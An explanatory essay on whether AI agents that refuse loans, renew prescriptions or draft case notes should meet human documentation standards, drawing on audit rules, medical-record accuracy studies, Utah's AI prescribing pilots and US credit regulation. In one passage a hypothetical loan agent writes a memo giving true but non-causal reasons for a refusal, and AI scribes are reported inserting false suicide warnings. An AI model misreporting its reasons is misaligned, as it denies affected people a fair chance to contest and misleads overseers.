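# Should AI agents meet the same documentation standards as the humans they replace?

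## What a record is, and what "the same standard" can mean

Documentation standards are the legal or professional rules on what people must write down about the decisions they make at work. Doctors and nurses keep charts, social services caseworkers write case notes, auditors keep working papers, and lenders explain refusals. Organisations now hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. Most documentation standards are written for human authors, and lawmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about what record an agent should leave when it does the work instead.

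### One loan, refused twice

In an invented case, an applicant asks a bank for $18,000 to buy a used car. She earns $3,600 a month and pays $1,340 of it toward debts. The new loan would add $400 a month, bringing the total to 48% of her income, above the 45% ceiling in the bank's written policy. She has been in her job for four months. But she has not missed a payment in six years, and the policy lets officers ask a manager for an exception. The loan officer reads the file, calls the employer, considers asking for an exception, decides against it and declines the loan.

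A year later the bank has given the officer's job to an AI agent. Another applicant arrives with the same figures, and the agent declines her too. Without any special instructions about paperwork, the two would leave roughly this:

| | The loan officer | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Application, pay slips and credit report in the file | The same documents, with the time at which the agent fetched each one |
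| Steps | One line about the call to the employer | An entry for every search, calculation, message and change to the loan system |
| Reasons | A half-page memo: debts too high for income, job too recent, payment history good but not enough for an exception | Whatever text the model generated along the way, if the bank saves it; a memo only if someone set the agent up to write one |
| Letter to the applicant | A short letter with the main reasons | A short letter with the main reasons |
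| Who decided | A name, a date and a personal lending limit | A software account and perhaps a model version |
| Afterwards | Her memory, while she stays at the bank | Nothing beyond what the bank has stored |

The letter appears in both columns because US law requires it. A lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse-action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or states the applicant's right to ask for them.

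The invented agent combines steps that banks now mostly automate one at a time. TD Bank's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists car loans among the types of loan for which many banks automate approval. Its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), describes software that sorts applications into automatic approvals, automatic refusals and two groups of recommendations that generally go to staff. Loans secured on an asset usually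 still get some manual review.

### Records, logs and reasons

A record is information that someone keeps as evidence of a decision or action, including who took it, when and on what basis. The international standard, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), similarly defines it as information that a person or organisation keeps "as evidence and as an asset" in the course of business or legal duty, and the Digital Preservation Coalition repeats this definition in its guidance. For information to count as evidence under the ISO standard, the keeper must be able to show that it arose in the normal course of business and that it is complete and unaltered. A memo the officer writes on the afternoon of the refusal meets that condition, but one she writes after the applicant complains does not, and neither does an agent's log if engineers can edit the entries. The standard does not require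 a human author, and it allows for software that routinely makes or manages records.

A log is a record that a computer system makes automatically as events happen. A statement of reasons is an explanation of a decision written for someone to read, such as the person affected, a supervisor or a court. Either can leave out what the other contains. The agent's log might show that it fetched the credit report at 14:02:11, calculated a ratio of 0.483 eight seconds later and then set the application's status to "declined". The log includes every step, but a reader cannot tell whether the agent declined the application because of the ratio or because of the four months in the job, or whether it considered an exception. The sentence "Your debts are too high in relation to your income" in the letter gives a reason, but the letter doesn't show which debts the bank counted.

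The ambiguity is older than computers. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys what different disciplines mean by accountability and traces two senses of the word "account". One comes from bookkeeping, where a steward laid out detailed figures for an auditor to check against a clear standard. The other comes from politics, where officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct persuasively to an assembly ten times a year. A log is an account in the bookkeeping sense, and a statement of reasons is an account in the political sense.

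Several groups want agents' logs to hold both steps and reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool use and outcomes together with "reasoning traces", meaning the plans the agent rejected and the influence of the information it looked up. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" that also record the policy conditions in force and any human override. But steps are much easier to capture than reasons. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, calls for an audit trail of what the agent did and why. The short code sample that accompanies this advice records a time, a session, the name of a function and whether it failed, but not the agent's reasons.

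Saving the model's own text would supply something that reads like a reason, but it is disputed whether that text is a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what actually produced the decision.

### Five jobs

ISO lists fourteen benefits of good record-keeping, including continuity after a disaster and the formation of cultural identity. Most have little bearing on a decision about one person, such as whether to approve a car loan. Five uses of a record matter for that kind of decision.

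A record lets the next worker carry on. Three months after the refusal, the applicant returns, now with seven months in her job, and a different officer opens the file. If the memo is decent, he doesn't have to start again. Auditors rely heavily on records for this purpose. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, lists who may need to read an audit file, including staff new to the client and an auditor who takes over from a predecessor.

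Writing a record also makes the person deciding think. An officer who has to put 48% next to 45% may catch a slip in her arithmetic, or may decide that six clean years deserve a call to the manager after all. The US telecommunications agency NTIA argued in *AI System Documentation* (2024) that documentation makes AI developers more reflective about effects such as discriminatory outputs, but it did not measure this. Documentation may also have a drawback, since Cranefield and Oren cite earlier work by March and Olsen in which people who expect to answer for a decision grow more cautious and attend more to extraneous matters. An agent's memo can affect its decision only if the model writes the memo first, so that the text becomes part of the material it works from. A memo generated after the agent has entered a refusal cannot have changed that refusal.

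Records also matter to the person being assessed. Suppose the credit report still lists a debt of $300 a month that the applicant cleared in the spring. Without it, her ratio is 40%, well within the policy. She can point out the mistake only if she learns that her debts decided the outcome, and the bank can check only if it kept the report. Under the *Documentation* guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, organisations that make significant decisions by purely automated means must document how people can get human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Builders of agents publish very little on this subject. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and frameworks about agents. It found that 37 clearly described traces of the agent's actions, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. A single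 coder did the main coding, on sources picked for their technical detail. The figures also cover only public documentation, and real deployments may have controls that nobody has published.

A record also has to prove, later, what happened. Two years on, the loan officer may have left the bank, and the agent's vendor may have replaced the model. The PCAOB lets auditors use spoken explanations to clarify written evidence, but not to replace it. Once the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds to it must give a name, a date and a reason. The firm must keep the file for seven years. For AI systems, the ICO suggests tracking every version of a model so that an organisation can explain why one version reached a result that an earlier or later one might not have.

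Finally, records show patterns across cases. No single file could show that the bank often grants exceptions to applicants from one suburb and hardly ever to those from another. The OCC tells its examiners to review exceptions in bulk. Many exceptions can mean that the bank is taking more risk than it wants or that its policy is too tight, and none can mean that the policy is too loose or too vague. The agent probably has the advantage here because its log entries are easier to count than half-page memos in ten officers' styles, provided the log has a place for exceptions that the agent considered and turned down.

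### The experienced outsider

AS 1215 also contains a test of whether a record is enough. The file must hold sufficient information for an experienced auditor, "having no previous connection with the engagement", to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the work, the evidence and the conclusions, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. "Experienced" means having a reasonable understanding of auditing and having studied the client's industry. The idea came from the US government's audit office, according to the background notes to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*. An amended AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026, with the wording of the test unchanged.

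The test is useful outside auditing because it specifies a reader and leaves the form open. Records can be on paper, in electronic files or in other media, and the amount of detail depends on factors such as the risk of error and how much judgement the work required. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion. This is more demanding than it may sound, because people seldom volunteer evidence against themselves.

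If an experienced lender from another bank reviewed the officer's file instead of the auditor, it would pass, because the lender could follow the calculation, see that the six clean years counted in the applicant's favour and find out who decided. The file would fail if it held only the letter and the credit report.

The agent's log is a harder case. The lender can use it to establish when the work was done, and how much was done, more exactly than from any memo. But if it lists 400 entries chronologically without marking the important ones, a reader may have all the information and still not understand the work. The PCAOB anticipates this problem too, and wants files organised so that they link clearly to the significant findings. The work was done by a software account and reviewed by nobody, so it is unclear whether anyone had the authority to refuse. OCC examiners check whether whoever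 approved a credit decision had enough authority under the bank's own limits.

Because the test's reader is an expert, a file that satisfies a visiting lender may be useless to the applicant. Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace rarely serves every audience. They propose separate views for developers, operators, auditors, users and affected people, all linked to the same identifier so that a later explanation stays tied to the event. The test also misses patterns across thousands of files because it is applied to one file at a time.

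### Same rule or same purpose

"The same standard" can mean the *same rule* or the *same purpose*. A same-rule standard requires the agent to produce the document the person had to produce, with the same contents and deadline. A same-purpose standard requires the agent's record to serve the purpose the person's record served, whatever form it takes.

A version of this choice arose in trade law when business moved from paper to electronic messages, because many statutes required something "written", "signed" or "original". The United Nations guide to the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce sets out a "functional equivalent approach", which starts by identifying what a paper requirement was for. Paper is legible to everyone, stays unaltered over time, can be copied for each party, carries a signature and is acceptable to courts. An electronic message that performs the relevant functions gets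 the same legal recognition. UNCITRAL, the UN commission behind the model law, also follows a principle of technological neutrality, so that lawmakers need not start again with each new technique. The guide also warns against holding electronic users to stricter security standards than paper users. This precedent is helpful but incomplete for agents, because they replace the human author, whom others could still question when records moved from paper to electronic messages.

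An agent can follow the same documentation rule as a loan officer and still fail to record why it refused a loan. Say the bank requires a memo within a day of each refusal, with headings for debts, employment and payment history. The agent fills in all three correctly within seconds. But suppose it refused the loan because the applicant's employer never answered its message, and its instructions were to decline any file still incomplete after an hour. The form has no heading for that, so the memo gives her debts and short employment as grounds. Both facts are true, but they didn't lead to the refusal. She pays off a credit card that cost her $160 a month, lowers her debt-to-income ratio to 44% and applies again. The agent refuses her again because the employer still doesn't answer messages. A human officer could also write a misleading memo that complies with the rule.

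A record can also serve its purpose without meeting the rule. Suppose the agent writes no memo. The bank, as deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use and answers for what it does), keeps a protected log, along with the documents exactly as the agent received them and the version of the policy in force. It marks the entry that triggered the refusal and names that trigger in the letter. A colleague can then pick up the case, the applicant can object, and an outsider can reconstruct the decision, but the bank is still in breach because the rule called for a memo.

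There is still a serious argument for the rule. An examiner can see in a minute whether a memo exists, whereas judging whether logs serve the memo's purpose takes time and skill, and a deployer will tend to find its own logs adequate. A "same purpose" standard also leaves open whose purpose counts. The federal safety standards that the OCC applies to loan documentation are already written in terms of purpose. The documents must support an informed lending decision, assess the borrower's ability to repay and keep the bank's claims enforceable. Those purposes protect the bank, and a record could serve all of them without giving a refused applicant any basis for contesting the decision.

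Equal treatment, in either sense, is only one option. A standard for agents could be stricter, for instance by requiring both the memo and a full log with rejected plans, which nobody asks of the loan officer. It could also be lighter, which has precedent among human lenders. The FDIC and the other federal banking agencies told banks that paperwork on small business and farm loans adds cost without improving credit quality when it goes beyond what a sound, justifiable decision needs. Or the standard could be different in kind. The ICO distinguishes documentation of a particular outcome from documentation of the process behind it, such as how a team tested a model and what its error rates are for different groups. A bank might keep only a brief file on each refusal but a detailed one on the agent that issues them, a kind of file it has never had to keep on a loan officer.

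## What clinicians and caseworkers must write down

A loan officer can record a refusal in half a page. Doctors, nurses and caseworkers write much more, partly because colleagues act on their notes within hours and partly because a mistake can damage someone's health or take away their only income. In the United States, a federal hospital rule, a professional code of ethics and a 1970 Supreme Court judgment set out much of what they must write down. Although these duties are decades old, researchers who compared medical notes with what happened in the same visits found that doctors often fall well short of them.

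### Charts, case notes and reasons

US hospitals must meet federal conditions to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the country's main public health insurance programmes. One of these, set out in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), requires them to keep a medical record for everyone they evaluate or treat. The record must contain enough information to justify the admission, support the diagnosis, and describe the patient's progress and response to treatment. Every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must authenticate it with a signature or an electronic equivalent. The patient's history and examination must be in the record within 24 hours of admission, and the whole record must be complete within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals must keep records for at least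 five years.

Much of this documentation is for the next worker. A doctor on the night shift needs the examination findings that evening and has little use for them a month later. The times and signatures help prove what happened if a patient dies or sues. Hospitals must also index their records by diagnosis and procedure so that staff can retrieve them to study patterns of care across cases. The requirements barely address the patient's chance to object, and patients' right to see their chart comes mainly from other laws.

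Hospital rules also require nurses to record some acts that no member of staff performed. When patients take their own medicines on the ward, a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the nurse to document each dose "as reported by the patient", so that a later reader can tell the nurse did not see the patient take it. The same kind of labelling would be useful in a chart that mixes a nurse's observations with a machine's.

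Social workers have a looser standard. Under section 3.04 of the US National Association of Social Workers' code, in *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities in Practice Settings*, they should take reasonable steps to make sure that records are accurate and reflect the services provided. Notes should contain enough detail, and be written soon enough, to help deliver those services and continue them later. They should leave out private information that isn't directly relevant. The section sets no deadline in hours and has no list of headings. It is already close to a same-purpose standard, and an agent's record could meet it in almost any form, provided that the next caseworker could use it.

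New Zealand's social work regulator, the SWRB, requires social workers to complete records as soon as possible after an event, so that colleagues know the current situation if an emergency arises. It also says that good records play a part in complaints and protect the social worker as well as the client. The protection for the worker has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, which has no licence to lose, although the agent's deployer may badly want that protection.

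Officials who can stop someone's benefits owe that person a chance to respond as well as a good file. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York challenged the way officials ended their aid. If a reviewing official agreed that a recipient was ineligible, aid stopped immediately, a letter explained why, and the recipient could ask for a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that this was too late for people who might have nothing else to live on. Before stopping aid, officials must give the recipient notice detailing the reasons and a chance to confront hostile witnesses and present arguments and evidence in person to whoever is deciding.

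After the hearing, the decision maker should state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind them, but does not have to write a full opinion or make formal findings of fact. The Court explained that the decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and that the official uses the statement to show that it does.

*Goldberg* requires a notice before the decision to end benefits and a statement of reasons after it. The notice lets the recipient respond while she still receives benefits, and the statement shows what the decision rested on. Neither serves its purpose unless the reasons given are the real ones, so an AI agent that ended benefits would have to explain its reasons accurately both times. Human officials can also misreport their own reasons.

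### Checking the notes against the visit

Both the hospital rule and the social workers' code call for accurate records. Checking a record's accuracy requires an independent account of the visit, which normally doesn't exist, so a few research teams have created their own.

*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 physicians' notes with hidden audio recordings of the visits. Eight actors, trained to play patients in four scripted cases, made the recordings during unannounced visits to 36 physicians. The notes contained 636 errors, or about six each, and nine in ten notes had at least one. Physicians had left out 455 findings and charted 181 that never took place. Leaving something out can be sensible, because a note that repeats the whole conversation is difficult to use, but it is hard to justify charting something that never happened. The errors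 also tended to favour the physician: 21 notes supported a higher bill than the recorded visit justified, while only 4 supported a lower one.

Hidden recorders cannot pick up a physical examination. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers shadow nine trainee doctors through 180 visits in two emergency departments. The doctors thought the study was about how they took histories and used their time. Three other doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy, after they learned the real purpose.

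Emergency notes usually include a "review of systems", in which the doctor goes through symptoms in up to 14 body systems, such as the heart, skin and digestion. The median note listed all 14, but the median recording supported five. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 listed systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the doctors used in 97 of 177 notes. Excluding that statement raises the figure to 54.2%. Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 examination entries that an onlooker could have verified, or 53.2%.

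An observer can miss a quick look in an ear, so an unconfirmed entry doesn't prove that a doctor lied. The team also gave doctors the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to more than one system. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of those areas (5%), compared with 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations (82%). The doctors seem to have examined the area the patient complained about, recorded it accurately and then filled in the rest of the form, often without doing the examinations.

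These subgroups are small, but there is a plausible explanation. Medicare's administrators began tying payment to documentation in 1995, and their rules have shaped what doctors write ever since. Electronic record systems can also insert ready-made text with a click. If an insurer pays partly by the length of a list, busy doctors will produce long lists. The resulting chart is tolerably useful for clinical care but meets the billing requirements only nominally. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the human rule to agents, because some of the chart's headings may be there because of an old payment formula.

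In a later study led by a different Weiner, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 ordinary primary care visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Clinicians and patients had all agreed to be filmed, which ought to have encouraged careful notes. Nearly half the notes still referred to information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript, and clinicians left out most of the issues that patients raised. When the clinician was the first to mention a psychosocial problem, such as not having enough food, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient mentioned it first.

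The reviewers also rated the general quality of the notes highly, giving them 4.6 out of 5 for internal consistency and 4.5 for comprehensibility. Even accuracy averaged 4.0, despite everything the reviewers could not verify. A supervisor who had only the notes would probably have been satisfied with them. The experienced outsider from the auditing standard would have the same difficulty, because a file can make sense to a stranger and still describe something that never happened.

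Some false entries are more deliberate than a template left unedited. In *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (Sharma, Kostis and Wilson, 2008), more than half of the physicians surveyed reported practices such as recording information they had not personally obtained or writing notes on patients they had not seen. The survey is old, and it groups together acts that differ in seriousness. Describing an examination of a patient one never met is much worse than copying a colleague's finding, which is sloppy.

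Lack of time is part of the problem. In the emergency study, the median doctor spent a total of 6.6 minutes taking the patient's history and examining them. Actually reviewing 14 systems would have taken most of that time. The team at the Veterans Affairs clinics also points out that clinicians do more of their record work after hours than they used to. This delay makes omissions more likely.

One remedy is to have a scribe write the note while the doctor talks to the patient. Scribes helped with 88 of the 180 emergency visits. Recordings confirmed 36.7% of the listed systems in those visits and 40.1% in the others. Berdahl and colleagues had too few cases to detect a modest difference, but there is no sign that scribes made the notes more accurate. The scribes filled in the same form for the same doctors, who could still edit it.

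All these counts come from medicine. A caseworker's home visit is harder to check because often no colleague is present and the family may be afraid to contradict the file. Medical charts fall far enough short of what the rules require that it matters whether "the same standard" means the rules or the usual practice. An AI agent that only matched the charts in these studies would leave a rather unreliable record, while one that met the hospital rule as written would do better than many of the doctors.

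### When software drafts the note

AI scribes, or transcription tools, already write many first drafts. They listen to a conversation and turn it into a note, which the worker corrects and approves. They give some idea of what goes wrong when software writes the record, though they are not AI agents in the sense used here, because a person is supposed to check each note.

British social workers have taken to these tools quickly. CARE (2026), a UK charity, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found them in use in 85 local authorities. CARE also says that 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through one platform, Accurx. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published its study of social work in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used the tools, as well as senior staff who buy and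 evaluate them, according to Local Government Lawyer. Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved time. Parker (2026), of the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people in their care, but that poorly reviewed outputs could have serious consequences.

The worst errors are hallucinations, statements that AI tools sometimes generate with no basis in the conversation. CARE reports that erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts have got into official records. Such an entry can affect a person for years. The next caseworker may treat a mother as a danger to herself, and she may never find out why.

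The hidden recordings showed that doctors invent findings too. But the unconfirmed examinations in the emergency study were mostly of body parts that had little to do with the visit, whereas a suicide warning is highly relevant. It would count against AI notes if their errors occurred at random, in trivial and vital facts alike. The institute's evidence cannot establish this because it comes from interviews, which do not give error rates for AI notes or for those that tired social workers write from memory after a visit.

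It is also unclear how many errors human review removes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, but vary significantly in their views of how accurate the tools are and what keeping a "human in the loop" involves. One social worker may compare the draft with her notes line by line, while another may skim it for names and dates. Their approvals look identical in the file, so a later reader can't tell how far to rely on either.

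The form itself may also be a problem. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. Templates were a leading suspected cause of the inaccurate medical notes, because unverified text stays in the chart. A language model given an empty heading such as "risk of self-harm" might well tend to fill it in. This is a guess, but councils could test it cheaply by running the same recordings through templates with and without the heading.

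Researchers who test AI-written medical notes have sensibly started with the standards for human ones. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) scored notes from AI scribes on seven qualities, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and conciseness, using criteria drawn partly from Canadian documentation policies for doctors. Testers gave each quality between one and three points and averaged the scores. Averaging can hide a serious error, because a note with a false suicide warning could get the lowest score for accuracy, full marks for everything else and an average of 2.7 out of 3.

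Counting individual facts is more informative. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024) staged 14 visits with professional actors and had two clinical experts list the key facts each note should report. With that list, a marker can separate what the software left out from what it got wrong, much as the hidden recordings allowed for physicians. But the model was given professional transcripts, so the study tested how well it summarised, not how well it transcribed speech, and the model is long out of date. A fairer trial would have a doctor and a current AI scribe write up the same real visits, check both notes against one recording, and report invented facts separately from omissions.

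An AI scribe's notes can be easier to check than a doctor's because the scribe records the conversation. To check doctors' notes, researchers have had to send in actors with recorders or, in *Lost in transcription* (2025), film 135 surgical ward rounds. If the deployer keeps the scribe's audio, a supervisor can settle a dispute over one sentence in a few minutes. There are good privacy reasons to delete the audio, but the note is then as hard to check as any other.

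### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let AI make the decision as well as write the note. A state office grants companies temporary relief from particular licensing rules so that they can test AI under agreed conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first such agreement for prescriptions, which lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although the heading still included the word "draft".

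A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. It then asks whether the drug is working and about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, and recent illnesses or laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. The system may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

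The hospital rule does not govern an online renewal service, but it gives a fair picture of a full chart entry to set beside the agreement:

| | Doctor's entry under the hospital rule | Doctronic's AI under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Information that supports the diagnosis and describes the response to treatment | A log of "every decision point", with no list of what counts as one |
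| Author | The person responsible authenticates the entry | A label tells the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI system |
| Retention period | At least five years | None stated; the company stores what continuity of care and quality assurance need |
| Physician review | Not a general requirement of the rule | Before sending, for the first 250 patients; afterwards, for the next 1,000; then 5–10% of renewals each month |
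| Reports to the state | Not part of the rule | Monthly figures, complaints and a redacted sample of cases |

The closest duty for human clinicians is in Utah's telehealth law, which requires providers to document a patient's relevant history and current symptoms. The Doctronic agreement treats the company's AI as complying with this requirement if it follows the question-and-answer procedure. This approach is reasonable because it serves the same purpose as the human requirement: the procedure collects what a doctor would need to write down.

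Telehealth providers must also generate and maintain medical records and make them available to each patient, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this requirement. The company promises a log "available for review", but the agreement doesn't specify who may review it, and a log of decision points might not be readable to a patient or her next doctor. Suppose the AI renews a blood pressure drug in March and the patient faints in May. Her new doctor will want to know whether she mentioned dizziness when she renewed, and the answer may well be in the log. The agreement waives no privacy law, so she may have a legal way to get data that the company holds, but that is weaker than a duty to create a usable chart.

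The agreement protects a provider from certain disciplinary action when the provider is only the named prescriber on a renewal and does not deal directly with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had no part in the decision. The pharmacist can learn this from the label, but could not from the name alone.

For the first 1,250 patients, physicians who review the renewals must assess whether each renewal was appropriate, whether the history was accurate, how well the system screened for drug interactions, and how good its clinical reasoning was. Doctronic must also report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for approvals and refusals. Few doctors have probably ever had a colleague review their charts for 1,250 consecutive patients. Utah therefore requires less documentation than usual about each patient but much more about the prescriber.

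Whether that is a fair trade depends on how doctors renew prescriptions now. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had gone live, wrote in April that each refill requires reassessment and clinical judgement, and urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. Doctronic wrote in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient or by asking a standard set of questions. The board could be right about what doctors should do, and Doctronic about what many of them do. If so, the AI's interview may fall short of the proper standard and still be more thorough than the renewal it replaces.

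The state continued the pilot. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called such agreements controlled tests and said that a physician was still reviewing every refill. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident, according to a status report in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had classed its disagreements with clinicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had anecdotes about more thorough medical histories but no robust evidence of benefit. Because physicians were still authorising every prescription, these early results provide little evidence of how the system performs without that review.

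In October 2026 Utah also allowed an AI to start treatment. Nolla Health's system prescribes from a short list of topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review again loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Full review before prescriptions are sent ends after 100 patients instead of Doctronic's 250, even though the AI is now issuing first prescriptions. The low risk of acne creams probably explains the earlier cutoff.

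For record-keeping, though, a first prescription is the harder case. A renewal relies on a diagnosis that a doctor presumably wrote down. The acne patient may not have been examined before, so unless the system saves its findings and why it chose one cream over another, a dermatologist may have no chart to consult. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla's parent company, allows the company to pass a patient's data to treating providers for care under the pilot, and to anyone else the patient chooses. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. A patient with a bad reaction can therefore bring a claim, but to win it she may need to show what she told the system and what was visible in her photographs.

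## Reasons for refusing credit, from people and from machines

Utah wrote special terms for each company that wanted its AI to prescribe, whereas US credit law has for decades applied one regulation both to lenders who rely on loan officers and to lenders who rely on scoring formulas. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, with no exemption for complex software. Credit refusals are therefore the clearest existing test of a single documentation rule for people and machines.

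The FDIC tells its examiners that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds that include religion, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. Having to give a reason for every refusal makes it harder for a lender to refuse credit on a forbidden ground.

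### Who gets a notice, and by when

Regulation B applies to both commercial and personal credit. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. It can communicate an approval by simply providing the money or credit card. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice within the same 30 days, giving either the specific reasons or the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. For a larger business, the lender must give notice within a reasonable time, which it may do orally, and must provide written reasons if the business requests them in writing within 60 days.

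Thirty days is a sensible limit for a loan officer with a pile of files. An agent that decides in seconds hardly needs that long. But if it chooses what to look up in each case, it may have no set of information that it "normally considers", and the bank would have to define one before anyone could tell when the 30 days began.

A lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the regulation, as reproduced by BankersOnline, the lender can't just say that it followed its "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Those answers could apply to almost any refusal and don't tell the applicant what went wrong. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but says in its commentary that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.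 It can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying that the period was too short.

These requirements would bar the agent from citing the applicant's debts and short employment when it had refused her car loan because her employer had not answered a message. The commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe what the lender considered. The bank also could not call the application incomplete, because that reason is available only when the applicant can provide the missing information and the lender has too little data to decide without it. An accurate letter would state that the bank could not verify her employment, and she could then ask her employer to reply.

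For consumer credit, lenders must keep applications and adverse-action notices for 25 months, according to a table of retention periods in Consumer Compliance Outlook. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months. Both periods are shorter than the five years for hospital records and the seven for audit files. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* accepts carbon copies, photocopies and microfilm, so the form of the record hardly matters.

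The retention rule covers what a lender has written or recorded, but it doesn't require anyone to write a memo. When a lender takes adverse action on an existing account, for example, the CFPB requires it to keep "any written or recorded information" about that action. If a loan officer has doubts but never records them, the bank has no record of them to keep. An agent's saved searches, calculations and drafts are arguably all recorded information, so the same wording could require a bank to keep far more about an agent's decision than about an officer's. A bank might respond by setting up its agent to save less, which the rule's wording doesn't clearly prevent.

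### Factors scored and factors reviewed

Every applicant is entitled to the same kind of notice, but the commentary has different instructions for finding the reasons, depending on how the lender decided:

| How the lender decided | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| By a credit scoring system | Only factors that the system actually scored, including every factor that was a principal reason |
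| By judgment | Factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed |
| By a score and then judgment | The stage that the applicant failed, or both stages if her score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal |
| By an automatic refusal | The specific factor that triggered it, such as a bankruptcy |

Under the commentary's instructions for scoring systems, a lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason for refusing credit, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. A loan officer would probably be embarrassed to write that down and would look for a more respectable reason, but the commentary does not allow that substitution.

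A lender also can't substitute someone else's explanation for its own. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score to refuse an applicant must list the key factors that lowered the score. The CFPB does not accept that list, or a disclosure that the lender used a credit report, as a statement of the lender's own reasons. If missed payments led to the refusal, the lender's letter must give missed payments as the reason. A bank whose agent buys outside scores would therefore still have to work out how the agent used them.

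Regulation B combines the two kinds of equality described earlier. The notice is a same-rule standard, because the regulation sets the same deadline and requires the principal reasons whoever decides. The instructions for finding those reasons are closer to a same-purpose standard, because the method depends on the kind of decision-maker but the aim is always to find a reason that actually played a part.

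### Where a language-model agent fits

The commentary does not mention language models, and an agent built on one doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. It is software, like a scoring system. But a traditional scorecard gives each factor a number of points, and a language model that reads pay slips and a credit report does not, so "factors actually scored" has no obvious meaning for it.

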